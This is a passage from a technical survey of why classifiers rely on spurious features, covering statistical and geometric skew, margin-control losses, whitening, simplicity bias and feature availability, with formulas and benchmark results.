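The simplest task of this kind adds no noise to either feature, so it has only four distinct inputs, one for each group. The core feature equals the label, $x_{\text{core}} = y$. The spurious feature equals $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. If $B = 1$, a classifier with weights $w_{\text{core}}$ and $w_{\text{spu}}$ gives every majority point a margin of $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}$ and every minority point a margin of $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}}$.

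The max-margin classifier requires both margins to be at least 1. Adding the two conditions gives $w_{\text{core}} \ge 1$, so the shortest valid weights are $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0$. This argument doesn't depend on the probability $p$, so the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature, however rare the minority is.

Gradient descent reaches that classifier only in the limit of endless training, and it starts off in a different direction. When all the weights are zero, every training example has the same loss and pushes the weights equally hard, in the direction $y\,x$. Averaged over the data, the push on the core weight is 1 and the push on the spurious weight is

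$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$$

With 90% agreement and $B = 1$, the spurious weight after the first step is 0.8 times the core weight.

Later steps dilute this reliance very slowly. For the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, and very small steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the training exactly:

$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t)$$

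Here $t$ is the training time. Putting $p = 0.9$ into these formulas gives the following weights.

| Training time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.80 (limit) |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 9$, or about 1.10, and never falls. Its share shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing. The core weight grows only with the logarithm of the training time, in line with the slow convergence that Xu and colleagues describe.

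The researchers call this effect *statistical skew*. They prove a version of it for every task that meets the five constraints, if the core features of the majority and the minority have the same distribution in the training data. The spurious feature's share of the score then shrinks like $1/\ln t$, times a factor that is zero at 50% agreement and grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%.

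This reliance causes no errors on the four-point dataset itself, because the margin of a minority point is $\ln(1 + 0.2t)$, which is positive for all $t > 0$. Errors appear if the spurious feature is stronger in use than in training. At $t = 100$, for instance, a misleading spurious value of 4 instead of 1 would flip the prediction.

They also appear if the spurious feature has a larger scale during training. After the first step, a minority point's score is proportional to $1 - (2p-1)B^2$, which is negative for any $B$ above 1.12 when $p = 0.9$. At $B = 10$ this expression equals $-79$, so later steps have a large error to correct.

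Weighting the groups equally would remove statistical skew, because the opposing effects of the majority and the minority would cancel. This fits the earlier finding that reweighting can't change the max-margin classifier but can help a large model if training stops early.

### Isolating the effect with duplicated images

In a real network, slow convergence and the choice of final classifier are hard to tell apart. Nagarajan and colleagues separated them by copying images:

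1. Take a set of images without any spurious feature.
2. Make two copies of the set. Add a spurious feature that agrees with the label to one copy and a spurious feature that disagrees to the other. Together they form the control dataset.
3. Duplicate the agreeing copy until it outnumbers the other by 10 to 1. This is the experimental dataset.

Both datasets contain the same distinct images, so they have the same max-margin boundary. If the network trained on the experimental dataset relies more on the spurious feature, the cause must be how often each image appears in the dataset.

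The researchers ran the experiment on two tasks. In one, a fully connected network classified handwritten digits with an extra image channel that was entirely on or entirely off. In the other, a ResNet classified small photographs from the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, each with a coloured line added. In both tasks, the network trained on the 10-to-1 data lost more accuracy when they changed the spurious feature's strength and its link with the label.

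This is good evidence that statistical skew affects real networks, but weaker evidence of how much the effect matters in an ordinary dataset, where minority examples also differ from majority ones. The CIFAR-10 version also had only 5,000 distinct images, so accuracy was low overall.

### Why more points cost more

The max-margin classifier ignored the spurious feature in the four-point dataset but relied on it in the digits experiment because digits vary. Some sevens are hard to tell from ones, and fitting a larger dataset means fitting more of these hard cases.

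Nagarajan and colleagues measured this by fitting max-margin classifiers to training sets of different sizes, using only the core features. The length of the weight vector, $\lVert w \rVert$, grew with the number of training points for the digits and for CIFAR-10. They don't prove that this must happen, but they suspect the cause is that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues give a similar explanation for the benefit of subsampling, based on the extreme points in large groups.

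Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest core-only weights that give every training point a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the shortest core-only weights that do so for the minority points alone. Because the minority is small, $w_{\text{min}}$ is much shorter than $w_{\text{all}}$. This gap in length is called *geometric skew*.

Suppose that $w_{\text{all}}$ has length 50, that $w_{\text{min}}$ has length 2, and that the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that uses only the core feature then needs weights of length 50. A classifier can instead give the spurious feature a weight of 1, which provides the whole margin for every majority point and subtracts 1 from the margin of every minority point. The core part must then give the minority points a margin of 2 instead of 1, so it needs twice $w_{\text{min}}$, which has length 4. The total length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2}$,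 or about 4.1. The max-margin classifier is the shortest one that gives every training point a margin of at least 1, so it can't be the core-only classifier.

(The example assumes that the weights fitted to the minority put no majority point on the wrong side. The researchers found that adding this requirement hardly changed the length for the digits or for CIFAR-10.)

Their theorem turns the example into bounds on the spurious weight. With $B = 1$ and $\kappa = \lVert w_{\text{min}} \rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$, the simplified version is

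$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_{\text{spu}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1$$

The full theorem adds small corrections, which vanish when $w_{\text{all}}$ has a large norm. In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.04, so the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature lowers a majority point's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any point that had a margin of 1. When fitting the minority requires as large a weight norm as fitting the whole dataset, $\kappa$ is 1 and the upper bound is zero, so the classifier does not rely on the spurious feature.

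The simplified lower bound is loose, as the researchers acknowledge. Their proof supports a stronger bound, close to $1 - 2\kappa$, which gives about 0.92 in the example. The difference matters at realistic group sizes. If the length of the weights grew with the square root of the number of points, a minority of 5% would give $\kappa \approx 0.22$. The simplified bound would guarantee a spurious weight of only 0.05, while the stronger one would guarantee about 0.55.

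Geometric skew can occur even when the label is certain, but it requires the core feature to vary. The spurious feature has no variation in these tasks, so in that narrower sense it is still the cleaner of the two. The objection therefore rules out noise that makes the label uncertain, but not differences in how much the two features vary.

The same reasoning may explain failures without an obvious correlation. In one experiment, the researchers tinted most training photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When all the test photographs were green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20 percentage points. The researchers attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

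Nagarajan and colleagues also show that a linear classifier does not rely on the spurious feature in these tasks when both skews are absent. They conclude that the two skews are probably the only reasons such a classifier fails on these tasks. They don't claim the same for deep networks or for tasks that break the constraints.

### When both features are free of noise

A model can have a positive spurious weight and still reach 100% test accuracy, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show with an example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They wanted to find conditions under which even a classifier that is not overparameterized does worse than guessing on the minority.

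In their data model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the spurious attribute $a$ agrees with it with probability $\rho$, and the input is

$$x = [\,B a,\; y,\; \delta\,], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{d-2})$$

The first number is the spurious feature, the second is the core feature, and the remaining $d - 2$ are noise unrelated to the label. A model can recover both $a$ and $y$ without error, so a difference in noise can't explain why it relies more on one feature than the other. The spurious feature has a larger scale, $B$, than the core feature and predicts the label less well.

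A linear classifier was trained by ordinary logistic regression on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and 90% agreement, then tested on data with only 10% agreement. A classifier that used the second number alone would be right every time. The trained one got 100% of the training examples right but less than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. On the test data, it was right on about 90% of the majority group and about 30% of the minority group. Its training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so training had not stalled. The classifier had used the spurious feature to fit the majority and the noise to memorize the minority.

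Their theorem describes when the max-margin classifier does this. Let $n$ be the number of training points and $k$ the number in the minority. For some constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ and a large enough $n$, the conditions are

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k}$$

Under these conditions, $B w_{\text{spu}} > w_{\text{core}}$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. The score of a new minority example, signed so that a positive value means a correct prediction, is $w_{\text{core}} - B w_{\text{spu}}$ plus a noise term that is equally likely to raise or lower it. When the inequality holds, $w_{\text{core}} - B w_{\text{spu}}$ is negative, so the classifier is wrong on more than half of such examples.

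The proof compares lengths, as in the argument about geometric skew. A spurious weight of $1/B$ gives each majority point a margin of 1 and costs almost nothing when $B$ is large. Each minority point then has a margin of $-1$, and the noise coordinates have to raise it by 2. The classifier can do this by memorizing the minority points as in the linear Gaussian model, with a multiple of about $2/d$ for each noise vector. The total squared length is about

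$$\frac{4k}{d} + \frac{1}{B^2}$$

which is small when the noise dimensions far outnumber the minority points. The researchers show that any classifier relying at least as much on the core feature has to be longer.

The result doesn't require more weights than training points. If $d$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the theorem still holds for large enough datasets with a small enough minority. Sagawa and colleagues had traced the failure they studied to models large enough to fit every training point by memorizing some of them. Here, a model with 300 weights fits 1,000 points because the core feature alone separates them, but training can still lead to a different solution.

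The theorem doesn't explain the run very well. With about 100 minority points and 300 dimensions, the formula above gives 1.34, which is more than the squared length of 1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature. The run also falls far short of the theorem's conditions. At $n = 1{,}000$, one step of the proof needs roughly 30,000 noise dimensions for each minority point, and the run had about three. Slow convergence probably explains much of the failure. With $B = 10$, the first gradient step gives the spurious feature eight times the core feature's weight and eighty times its influence on the score. Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to the preference for large margins, but their experiment doesn't separate that preference from statistical skew.

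Penalizing large weights did not solve the problem. In a version with $d = 800$, the best penalty brought test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse than no penalty. This is probably because the penalty limits the total weight, and the spurious feature's larger scale means that the same weight affects the output ten times as much there as on the core feature. A small neural network with 200 hidden units also failed. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 passes over 3,000 training examples.

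### Losses that even out the margins

The usual loss always falls as the margin grows, so training can make the majority's margins much larger than the minority's. Puli and colleagues propose aiming for equal margins instead, because a classifier that uses only the core feature gives every point the same margin, while relying on the spurious feature makes the margins differ between the two groups.

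In this data model, if there are more training points than dimensions, the core-only classifier is the only one with the same margin on every training point. Equal margins require the weights $w$ to satisfy $y_i\, w \cdot x_i = b$ for each point, where $b$ is the shared margin. This gives more equations than weights, and random noise makes it practically impossible for any weights other than the core-only classifier's to satisfy them all.

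The researchers tested four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. They call the approach *margin control*. The simplest, known as spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared margin:

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}) + \lambda m^2$$

Other researchers had already proposed this loss for a different reason. A second loss uses the gentler penalty $\lambda \log(1 + m^2)$. A third follows the usual loss up to a chosen margin and then rises as its mirror image, and a fourth scales down large margins before calculating the loss. On the synthetic data, all four did far better than the usual loss, and spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy.

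The real-data tests used Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which the label "toxic" correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. Each cell in the table gives two worst-group accuracies, the first with model settings chosen using group labels in the validation data and the second with settings chosen without them. Correct-n-Contrast guesses the groups from a first network, then trains a second network to give examples with the same label similar representations.

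| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% / 69.1% | 72.8% / 57.5% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 71.7% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0% / 60.0% | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.8% / 61.4% |
| Margin control, lowest of four | 75.9% / 74.5% | 79.4% / 70.3% | 67.8% / 65.6% |
| Margin control, highest of four | 80.5% / 78.7% | 82.8% / 76.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

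Every margin-control loss beat ordinary training on every dataset. The advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest without group labels, because those methods need the labels to choose good settings. Margin control also takes less computation, since it trains only one network.

The comparison has weaknesses. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and on CelebA the ordinary result had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Just Train Twice scored 15 points lower on Waterbirds than Liu and colleagues had reported. Uneven margins are probably only part of the problem on Waterbirds, because 80.5% is well below the 92.9% that last-layer retraining reached with a balanced set of labelled images.

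Ordinary training on CelebA reached a far higher worst-group accuracy in Puli and colleagues' experiments than the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard settings. Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights could change this accuracy by more than 20 points. In their best run, the majority and minority had similar losses of about 0.4, and so similar margins. They suggest that when both settings are large, training is too unstable for the margins to grow, which would have much the same effect as margin control.

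### Squared error also favours the majority

If the pursuit of large margins were the only cause, a loss that doesn't pursue them should be safe. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that it isn't. They study squared error, which for labels of $+1$ and $-1$ is

$$(y - f(x))^2 = (1 - m)^2$$

This loss penalizes a margin of 3 as much as a margin of $-1$, so it already pushes all margins toward the same value.

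Their data consist of several clusters, with the majority groups forming the large ones. In the simplest case, the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and one unit from the origin, and the points in each cluster scatter around its centre with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If a cluster contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data, the size of the weight that a linear model gives to its direction is

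$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

If a large cluster has 45% of the data and a small one has 5%, then with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ the weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the direction of the large cluster counts two and a half times as much. With $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98. The imbalance comes from the scatter within clusters and nearly disappears when the scatter is very small.

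The same result holds for spectral decoupling with a strong penalty. A large $\lambda$ keeps the margins close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line, $\log 2 - m/2$. Adding the squared penalty turns this line into a parabola, which is squared error with a smaller target. Lim and colleagues prove that the decision boundary converges to the squared-error boundary as the penalty grows. In a two-dimensional test with a small neural network, the boundaries already nearly matched at a penalty of 1.

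This doesn't contradict the theorem about equal margins. In the data model of Puli and colleagues, the core feature is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$, so a core-only classifier makes every margin equal, and minimising squared error would produce that classifier. In the cluster model, no linear classifier can make all the margins equal, so minimising squared error favours the groups with the most points.

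The clusters are also only *nearly* separable, so the core feature does not predict the label quite perfectly. The reply therefore supports only the conclusion that margin control can fail when the core feature varies between examples, as it does in any photograph, and that maximizing margins is then not the only cause of the bias. It is less certain how much of the bias remains in a deep network, because the proof covers linear models with unlimited data.

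### Whitening a network's features

In the noise-free model, the spurious feature dominated largely because of its scale. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) try to remove that advantage directly in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the features of an already trained network, as in last-layer retraining. *Whitening* transforms those features so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

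To see why this could help, describe the data by its independent directions of variation, where direction $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$. If $v_k$ is the influence that a classifier gives to a typical amount of variation in that direction, the squared length of its weights is

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A small weight in a high-variance direction can have a large influence on the model's output. In the noise-free model with $B = 10$, the spurious feature has a variance of about 100 and the core feature a variance of 1, so the same influence requires a squared weight about a hundredth as large on the spurious feature. A penalty on large weights also favors the spurious feature, which fits its poor results there. After whitening, the same influence requires the same squared weight in every direction.

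Whitening is closely related to margin control, because finding the max-margin classifier on whitened data is equivalent to minimizing the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. This penalizes margins that are larger than necessary, so the classifier tends toward equal margins.

They tested the idea on synthetic data with 1,000 points, 90% agreement and a spurious feature five times the scale of the core feature. Both features had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before scaling, far too little to leave real doubt about the label. With fewer noise coordinates than training points, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy in every group. With more noise coordinates than points, accuracy was lower but still well above that of ordinary training.

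They also derive the weights in the limit of large datasets for the case with more noise coordinates than points. At the noise level of their test, the core feature gets a weight of about 0.97, and the spurious feature has an influence of about 0.02, whatever its scale. If the noise variance of both features rises from 0.01 to 1, the same formulas give a core weight of 0.40 and a spurious influence of 0.24. Whitening can remove an advantage that comes from scale, but the spurious feature can still help the classifier when the core feature is noisy.

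On Waterbirds, whitening the features of a ResNet-50 raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points without group labels. Whitening also helped on CelebA. Scaling each feature to a variance of 1, without removing the correlations between features, did 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds, or about 10 points worse than leaving the features unchanged. Adding whitening to last-layer retraining improved the result on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other datasets.

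Whitening had no significant effect on an ordinary probe for MultiNLI either. The method assumes that the spurious feature lies in the high-variance directions, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that this may not hold for negation words. After whitening, the classifier relied on lower-variance directions, but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same.

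## Synthetic models in which the spurious feature is easier to extract

Whitening removes the advantage a feature gets from its scale. A feature can also be easier to use because it follows a simpler pattern or fills more of the picture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input, from *predictivity*, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. If availability alone can make a model favour the spurious feature, that feature doesn't have to be the less noisy one.

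### A digit stacked on a photograph

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules before complicated ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured it with pictures made of two halves, a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every picture in the other pairs a one with a truck.

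Either half is enough to predict the label well. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. To find out which half a network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of another picture chosen at random. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 here for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Network | Digits shuffled | Photographs shuffled |
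|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference even to the networks' confidence, so the networks had ignored the cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining also worked less well on pictures of this kind.

This experiment can't separate the effect of simplicity from that of noise, because the digit is both simpler and more reliable than the other half of the picture. A network that classifies every picture correctly from the digit can't improve its accuracy by learning about trucks, and the training data contain no minority examples that it would misclassify by relying on the digit.

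### A noisy simple feature against clean complex ones

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the simple feature is the noisier one. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A *linear* feature needs one, because negative examples have low values and positive examples have high values. In a *7-slab* feature, the classes alternate across seven bands of values, so the boundary needs six.

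Each example has one linear feature and 49 slab features. For 10% of the examples, the linear feature is near zero and unrelated to the label, so a classifier using only this feature can reach at most 95% accuracy. Each slab feature predicts the label perfectly.

Six fully connected networks of different sizes had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling the linear feature reduced their test accuracy to 50%, so they were using only that feature. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, which suggests that they memorized most of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified. The networks could have done better, because they reached 100% when trained on the slabs with the linear feature removed.

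This result shows that a network does not always rely on the cleaner signal. Relying on the spurious feature lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary test data by five points, whereas in the Gaussian model it improved average accuracy.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. The first input is $x_1 = y$, the second is 0 for negative examples and $+1$ or $-1$ at random for positive ones, and the remaining $d-2$ inputs are noise. At the start of training, the gradient for a weight depends roughly on the average of $y$ times its input, which is 1 for the linear feature and 0 for the slab, because the positive examples on either side cancel out. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer reaches almost zero test error after a fixed number of steps, with weights on the linear feature that are larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. By then, few errors remain from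 which to learn the slab.

This definition of simplicity is harder to apply to photographs, because nobody knows how many straight pieces it takes to separate waterbirds from landbirds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work on simplicity bias used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a "feature".

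### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary the two properties independently. They generate each example in three steps:

1. Choose a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$.
2. Draw a spurious feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$ from normal distributions centred on $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$. Both have a variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.6.
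3. Multiply each feature by an *amplification*, $\alpha_s$ or $\alpha_c$, lay it along a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and add the two together:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are the random directions. A feature's predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that its sign matches the label. It depends only on the feature's centre $\mu$, with $\mu = 1.28$ giving $\rho = 0.9$ and $\mu = 1.04$ giving $\rho = 0.85$. Amplification multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it changes a feature's availability without changing its predictivity.

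The best classifier uses both features, so some reliance on the spurious one is not a fault. The researchers therefore compare each network with the best classifier for the same data. They ask both to classify $n = 900$ points spread evenly over the possible values of the two features. With predictions $\hat{y}_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, reliance on the spurious feature is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\, \text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

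A model's reliance is $+1$ if it uses only the spurious feature and $-1$ if it uses only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus the best classifier's.

In one run, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the spurious feature 0.85, with an amplification ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ of 64. The best classifier, calculated from the formulas, gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the spurious one. Its accuracy is 90.7%, barely better than that of the core feature alone, and its reliance is about $-0.67$.

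The network relied on the spurious feature more than this. It had eight layers of 128 units and used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. But a positive bias doesn't always mean the network relies mostly on the spurious feature. With these settings, a network that used both features equally would have a bias of 0.67. One network the researchers plot has a bias of 0.53, which at these settings would mean it relied slightly more on the core feature.

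Deeper networks trained on the same data had a larger bias. When the two features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or tanh (an S-shaped function) had a larger bias than linear ones. Passing the core feature through random nonlinear layers, which made it harder to extract, also increased the bias.

A theoretical analysis of very wide ReLU networks finds that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of $\alpha\mu$. If the spurious feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, the network would be more sensitive to the spurious feature once its amplification was more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. This result gives only the direction of the bias, and the effect could be tiny. It also rests on several approximations, and the two features first differ in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

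### Object size in pictures

In an image, a feature's availability may depend on how many pixels show it. Hermann and colleagues tested this with pictures of a circle and a square at random positions. Each shape's colour gave the value of one feature, and the circle's colour was the spurious one. When both colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger. With a circle four times the size of the square, the network was biased toward the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

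The researchers tried something similar on Waterbirds. Making the background less predictive reduced the network's reliance on it, as expected. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, or turning the background grey also reduced this reliance, even though the correlation stayed the same. These changes helped networks pretrained on ImageNet too.

The Waterbirds results are weaker evidence for the effect of availability than the circle results. A larger bird shows more detail of its beak and plumage, so it may be a cleaner signal as well as a more available one. Removing the colour from a lake could also make it harder to distinguish from land. Enlarging a circle, by contrast, does not change the link between its colour and the label.

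### Why linear models did well here

Linear networks had hardly any shortcut bias in these experiments, although the proofs discussed earlier show that linear classifiers can fail badly. The two findings are compatible because the experiments and the proofs used different data, training objectives and measures.

Hermann and colleagues had 3,200 training examples, and the 100 numbers in each input were combinations of only two features, so their linear models had no separate noise coordinates in which to memorize exceptions. Puli and colleagues' classifier had 298 noise coordinates and 1,000 training examples, whereas the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues requires far more noise coordinates than examples.

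Scale alone can't explain the difference, since an amplification ratio of 64 is much larger than the factor of 10 that Puli and colleagues used. Scale matters when something limits the size of the weights, as in a max-margin classifier. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, which has a single best linear solution when data are plentiful. Making a feature 64 times larger just makes its best weight 64 times smaller, and the predictions stay the same. (Stopping training early would still favour the larger feature.)

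Shortcut bias does not count reliance on the spurious feature when that reliance improves average accuracy, whereas worst-group accuracy still reflects the errors it causes. In the Gaussian model, the predictor with the best average accuracy misclassified 54% of minority examples, but its shortcut bias would be zero by definition.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but the proof uses yet another measure. It assumes that examples with the same label hardly vary. Under that assumption, their formulas make the output proportional to

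$$\alpha_s^2 \mu_s z_s + \alpha_c^2 \mu_c z_c$$

which strongly favours the amplified feature. The theorem still counts this network as unbiased, because it measures whether the output changes shape when the average example is rescaled, and in this case the output can only have one shape. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that linear models can avoid the shortcut.

### Ease of learning as a property of the covariance

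*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* analyses when linear models rely on the spurious feature. It measures this reliance by replacing the core part of an example with that of an unrelated one. If the model's output still varies with the original label, the model must be using the spurious part.

With no penalty on large weights and more examples than input dimensions, this measure is zero on average. A *ridge* penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights to the loss, makes it positive. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that the label equals a core feature with variance 1, and that a spurious feature with standard deviation $s$ has a correlation of $r$ with it. With unlimited data, the influence of the spurious feature (its weight times $s$) is

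$$\frac{\lambda r s^2}{(1+\lambda)(s^2+\lambda) - r^2 s^2}$$

This is zero when $\lambda = 0$, whatever the scale. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, scale makes a large difference:

| Standard deviation of the spurious feature | Influence of the core feature | Influence of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.58 |

Real features consist of many numbers, so the paper describes them with covariance matrices, which record how the numbers vary together. It measures how easy the spurious feature is to learn by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix $\Sigma_{ss}$, meaning the variance in the direction where the feature varies most. It measures the link between the two features with

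$$S = \Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{cs}$$

where $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the covariance of the core feature and $\Sigma_{sc}$ and $\Sigma_{cs}$ are the covariances between the two. For normally distributed data, $S$ is the variation left in the spurious feature once the core feature is known. The paper proves an upper limit on the model's reliance that rises with the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{ss}$ and falls as the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ grows.

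Noise still matters in this account, because $S$ measures how much the spurious feature varies independently of the core feature. The limit increases when the spurious feature has less of this noise or more variance in its main direction.

The researchers tested the second effect on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. They whitened the backgrounds to different degrees, which spread the variation more evenly over all directions. They divided the largest eigenvalue by the total variance so that the size of the feature didn't affect the comparison. As the backgrounds were whitened more, models relied on them less but had a higher loss on ordinary test images.

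The paper may also explain why Hermann and colleagues found a bias in nonlinear networks but hardly any in linear ones. It proves that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, even if the developer adds none. In one example with tanh units and 2,000 training examples of 800 numbers each, the extra penalty was about 0.05. The proof doesn't cover ReLU or networks that train their first layer. But an ordinary two-layer ReLU network did rely on spurious features even when trained with almost no penalty, as this explanation would predict.

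### Which feature a network learns first

A network may learn the easier feature sooner, which matters because its early errors determine what it learns next. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculated the speed of learning at the very start of training. Let $p$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label, and let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the core and spurious features. In their model of a very wide network, the initial speeds are

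$$\text{core: } \frac{\beta_c}{2}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \frac{\beta_s(2p-1)}{2}$$

The network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if $\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c$. At the 95% agreement in Waterbirds, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature for this to happen. The network then initially gets worse on minority examples, because the spurious feature pushes their scores toward the wrong label faster than the core feature pushes them toward the right one.

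The four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues leads to the same condition, with the square of a feature's scale as its strength.

Fazla and Hashemi also measured the order of learning on Waterbirds. At intervals during training, they gave a ResNet-50 images of the bird alone and the background alone. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

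Their formula describes how correlation and strength combine, but not what makes a feature strong, because they deliberately leave strength undefined. They also assume that separate parts of the network process the two features. The proof covers only an initial period of training, of unspecified length, so it doesn't establish what the network will rely on at the end.

### A ratio that mixes noise with magnitude

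Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a longer stretch of training and define strength. Each input is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a spurious vector $v_s$ and random noise. The two-layer network is trained with squared error.

In the first phase, each feature's contribution grows at a rate proportional to the square of the feature's length. When the classes are equally common and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the spurious feature's contribution grows $0.9\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2 / \lVert v_c\rVert^2$ times as fast as the core feature's, regardless of the noise.

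It enters in the second phase, when the network has found roughly the best linear rule but has not yet learned much beyond it. The result depends on each feature's *noise-to-signal ratio*, defined as

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise that affects the feature. For majority examples, Yang and colleagues prove that the core feature contributes at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}$$

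to an output whose target is $+1$ or $-1$. If $R_s$ is much smaller than $R_c$, the network's early predictions for the majority therefore follow the spurious feature almost exclusively. A slightly smaller ratio isn't enough, because the limit is above 1 until $R_s$ falls below about 70% of $R_c$. The theorem also assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

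This seems to support the idea that models prefer less noisy features, but a feature can have a low ratio because it has little noise or because it is large. The following invented cases, each with a core feature of length 1 and noise 1, show the difference:

| Spurious feature | Length | Noise | $R_s/R_c$ | First-phase speed, relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner, same size | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
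| Larger, same noise | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Larger, with noise scaled up too | 10 | 10 | 1 | 90 |

The first two cases have the same second-phase limit, although the spurious feature is less noisy only in the first. In the third case, the limit is 1.41, which rules nothing out, but the spurious feature still starts with a very large advantage.

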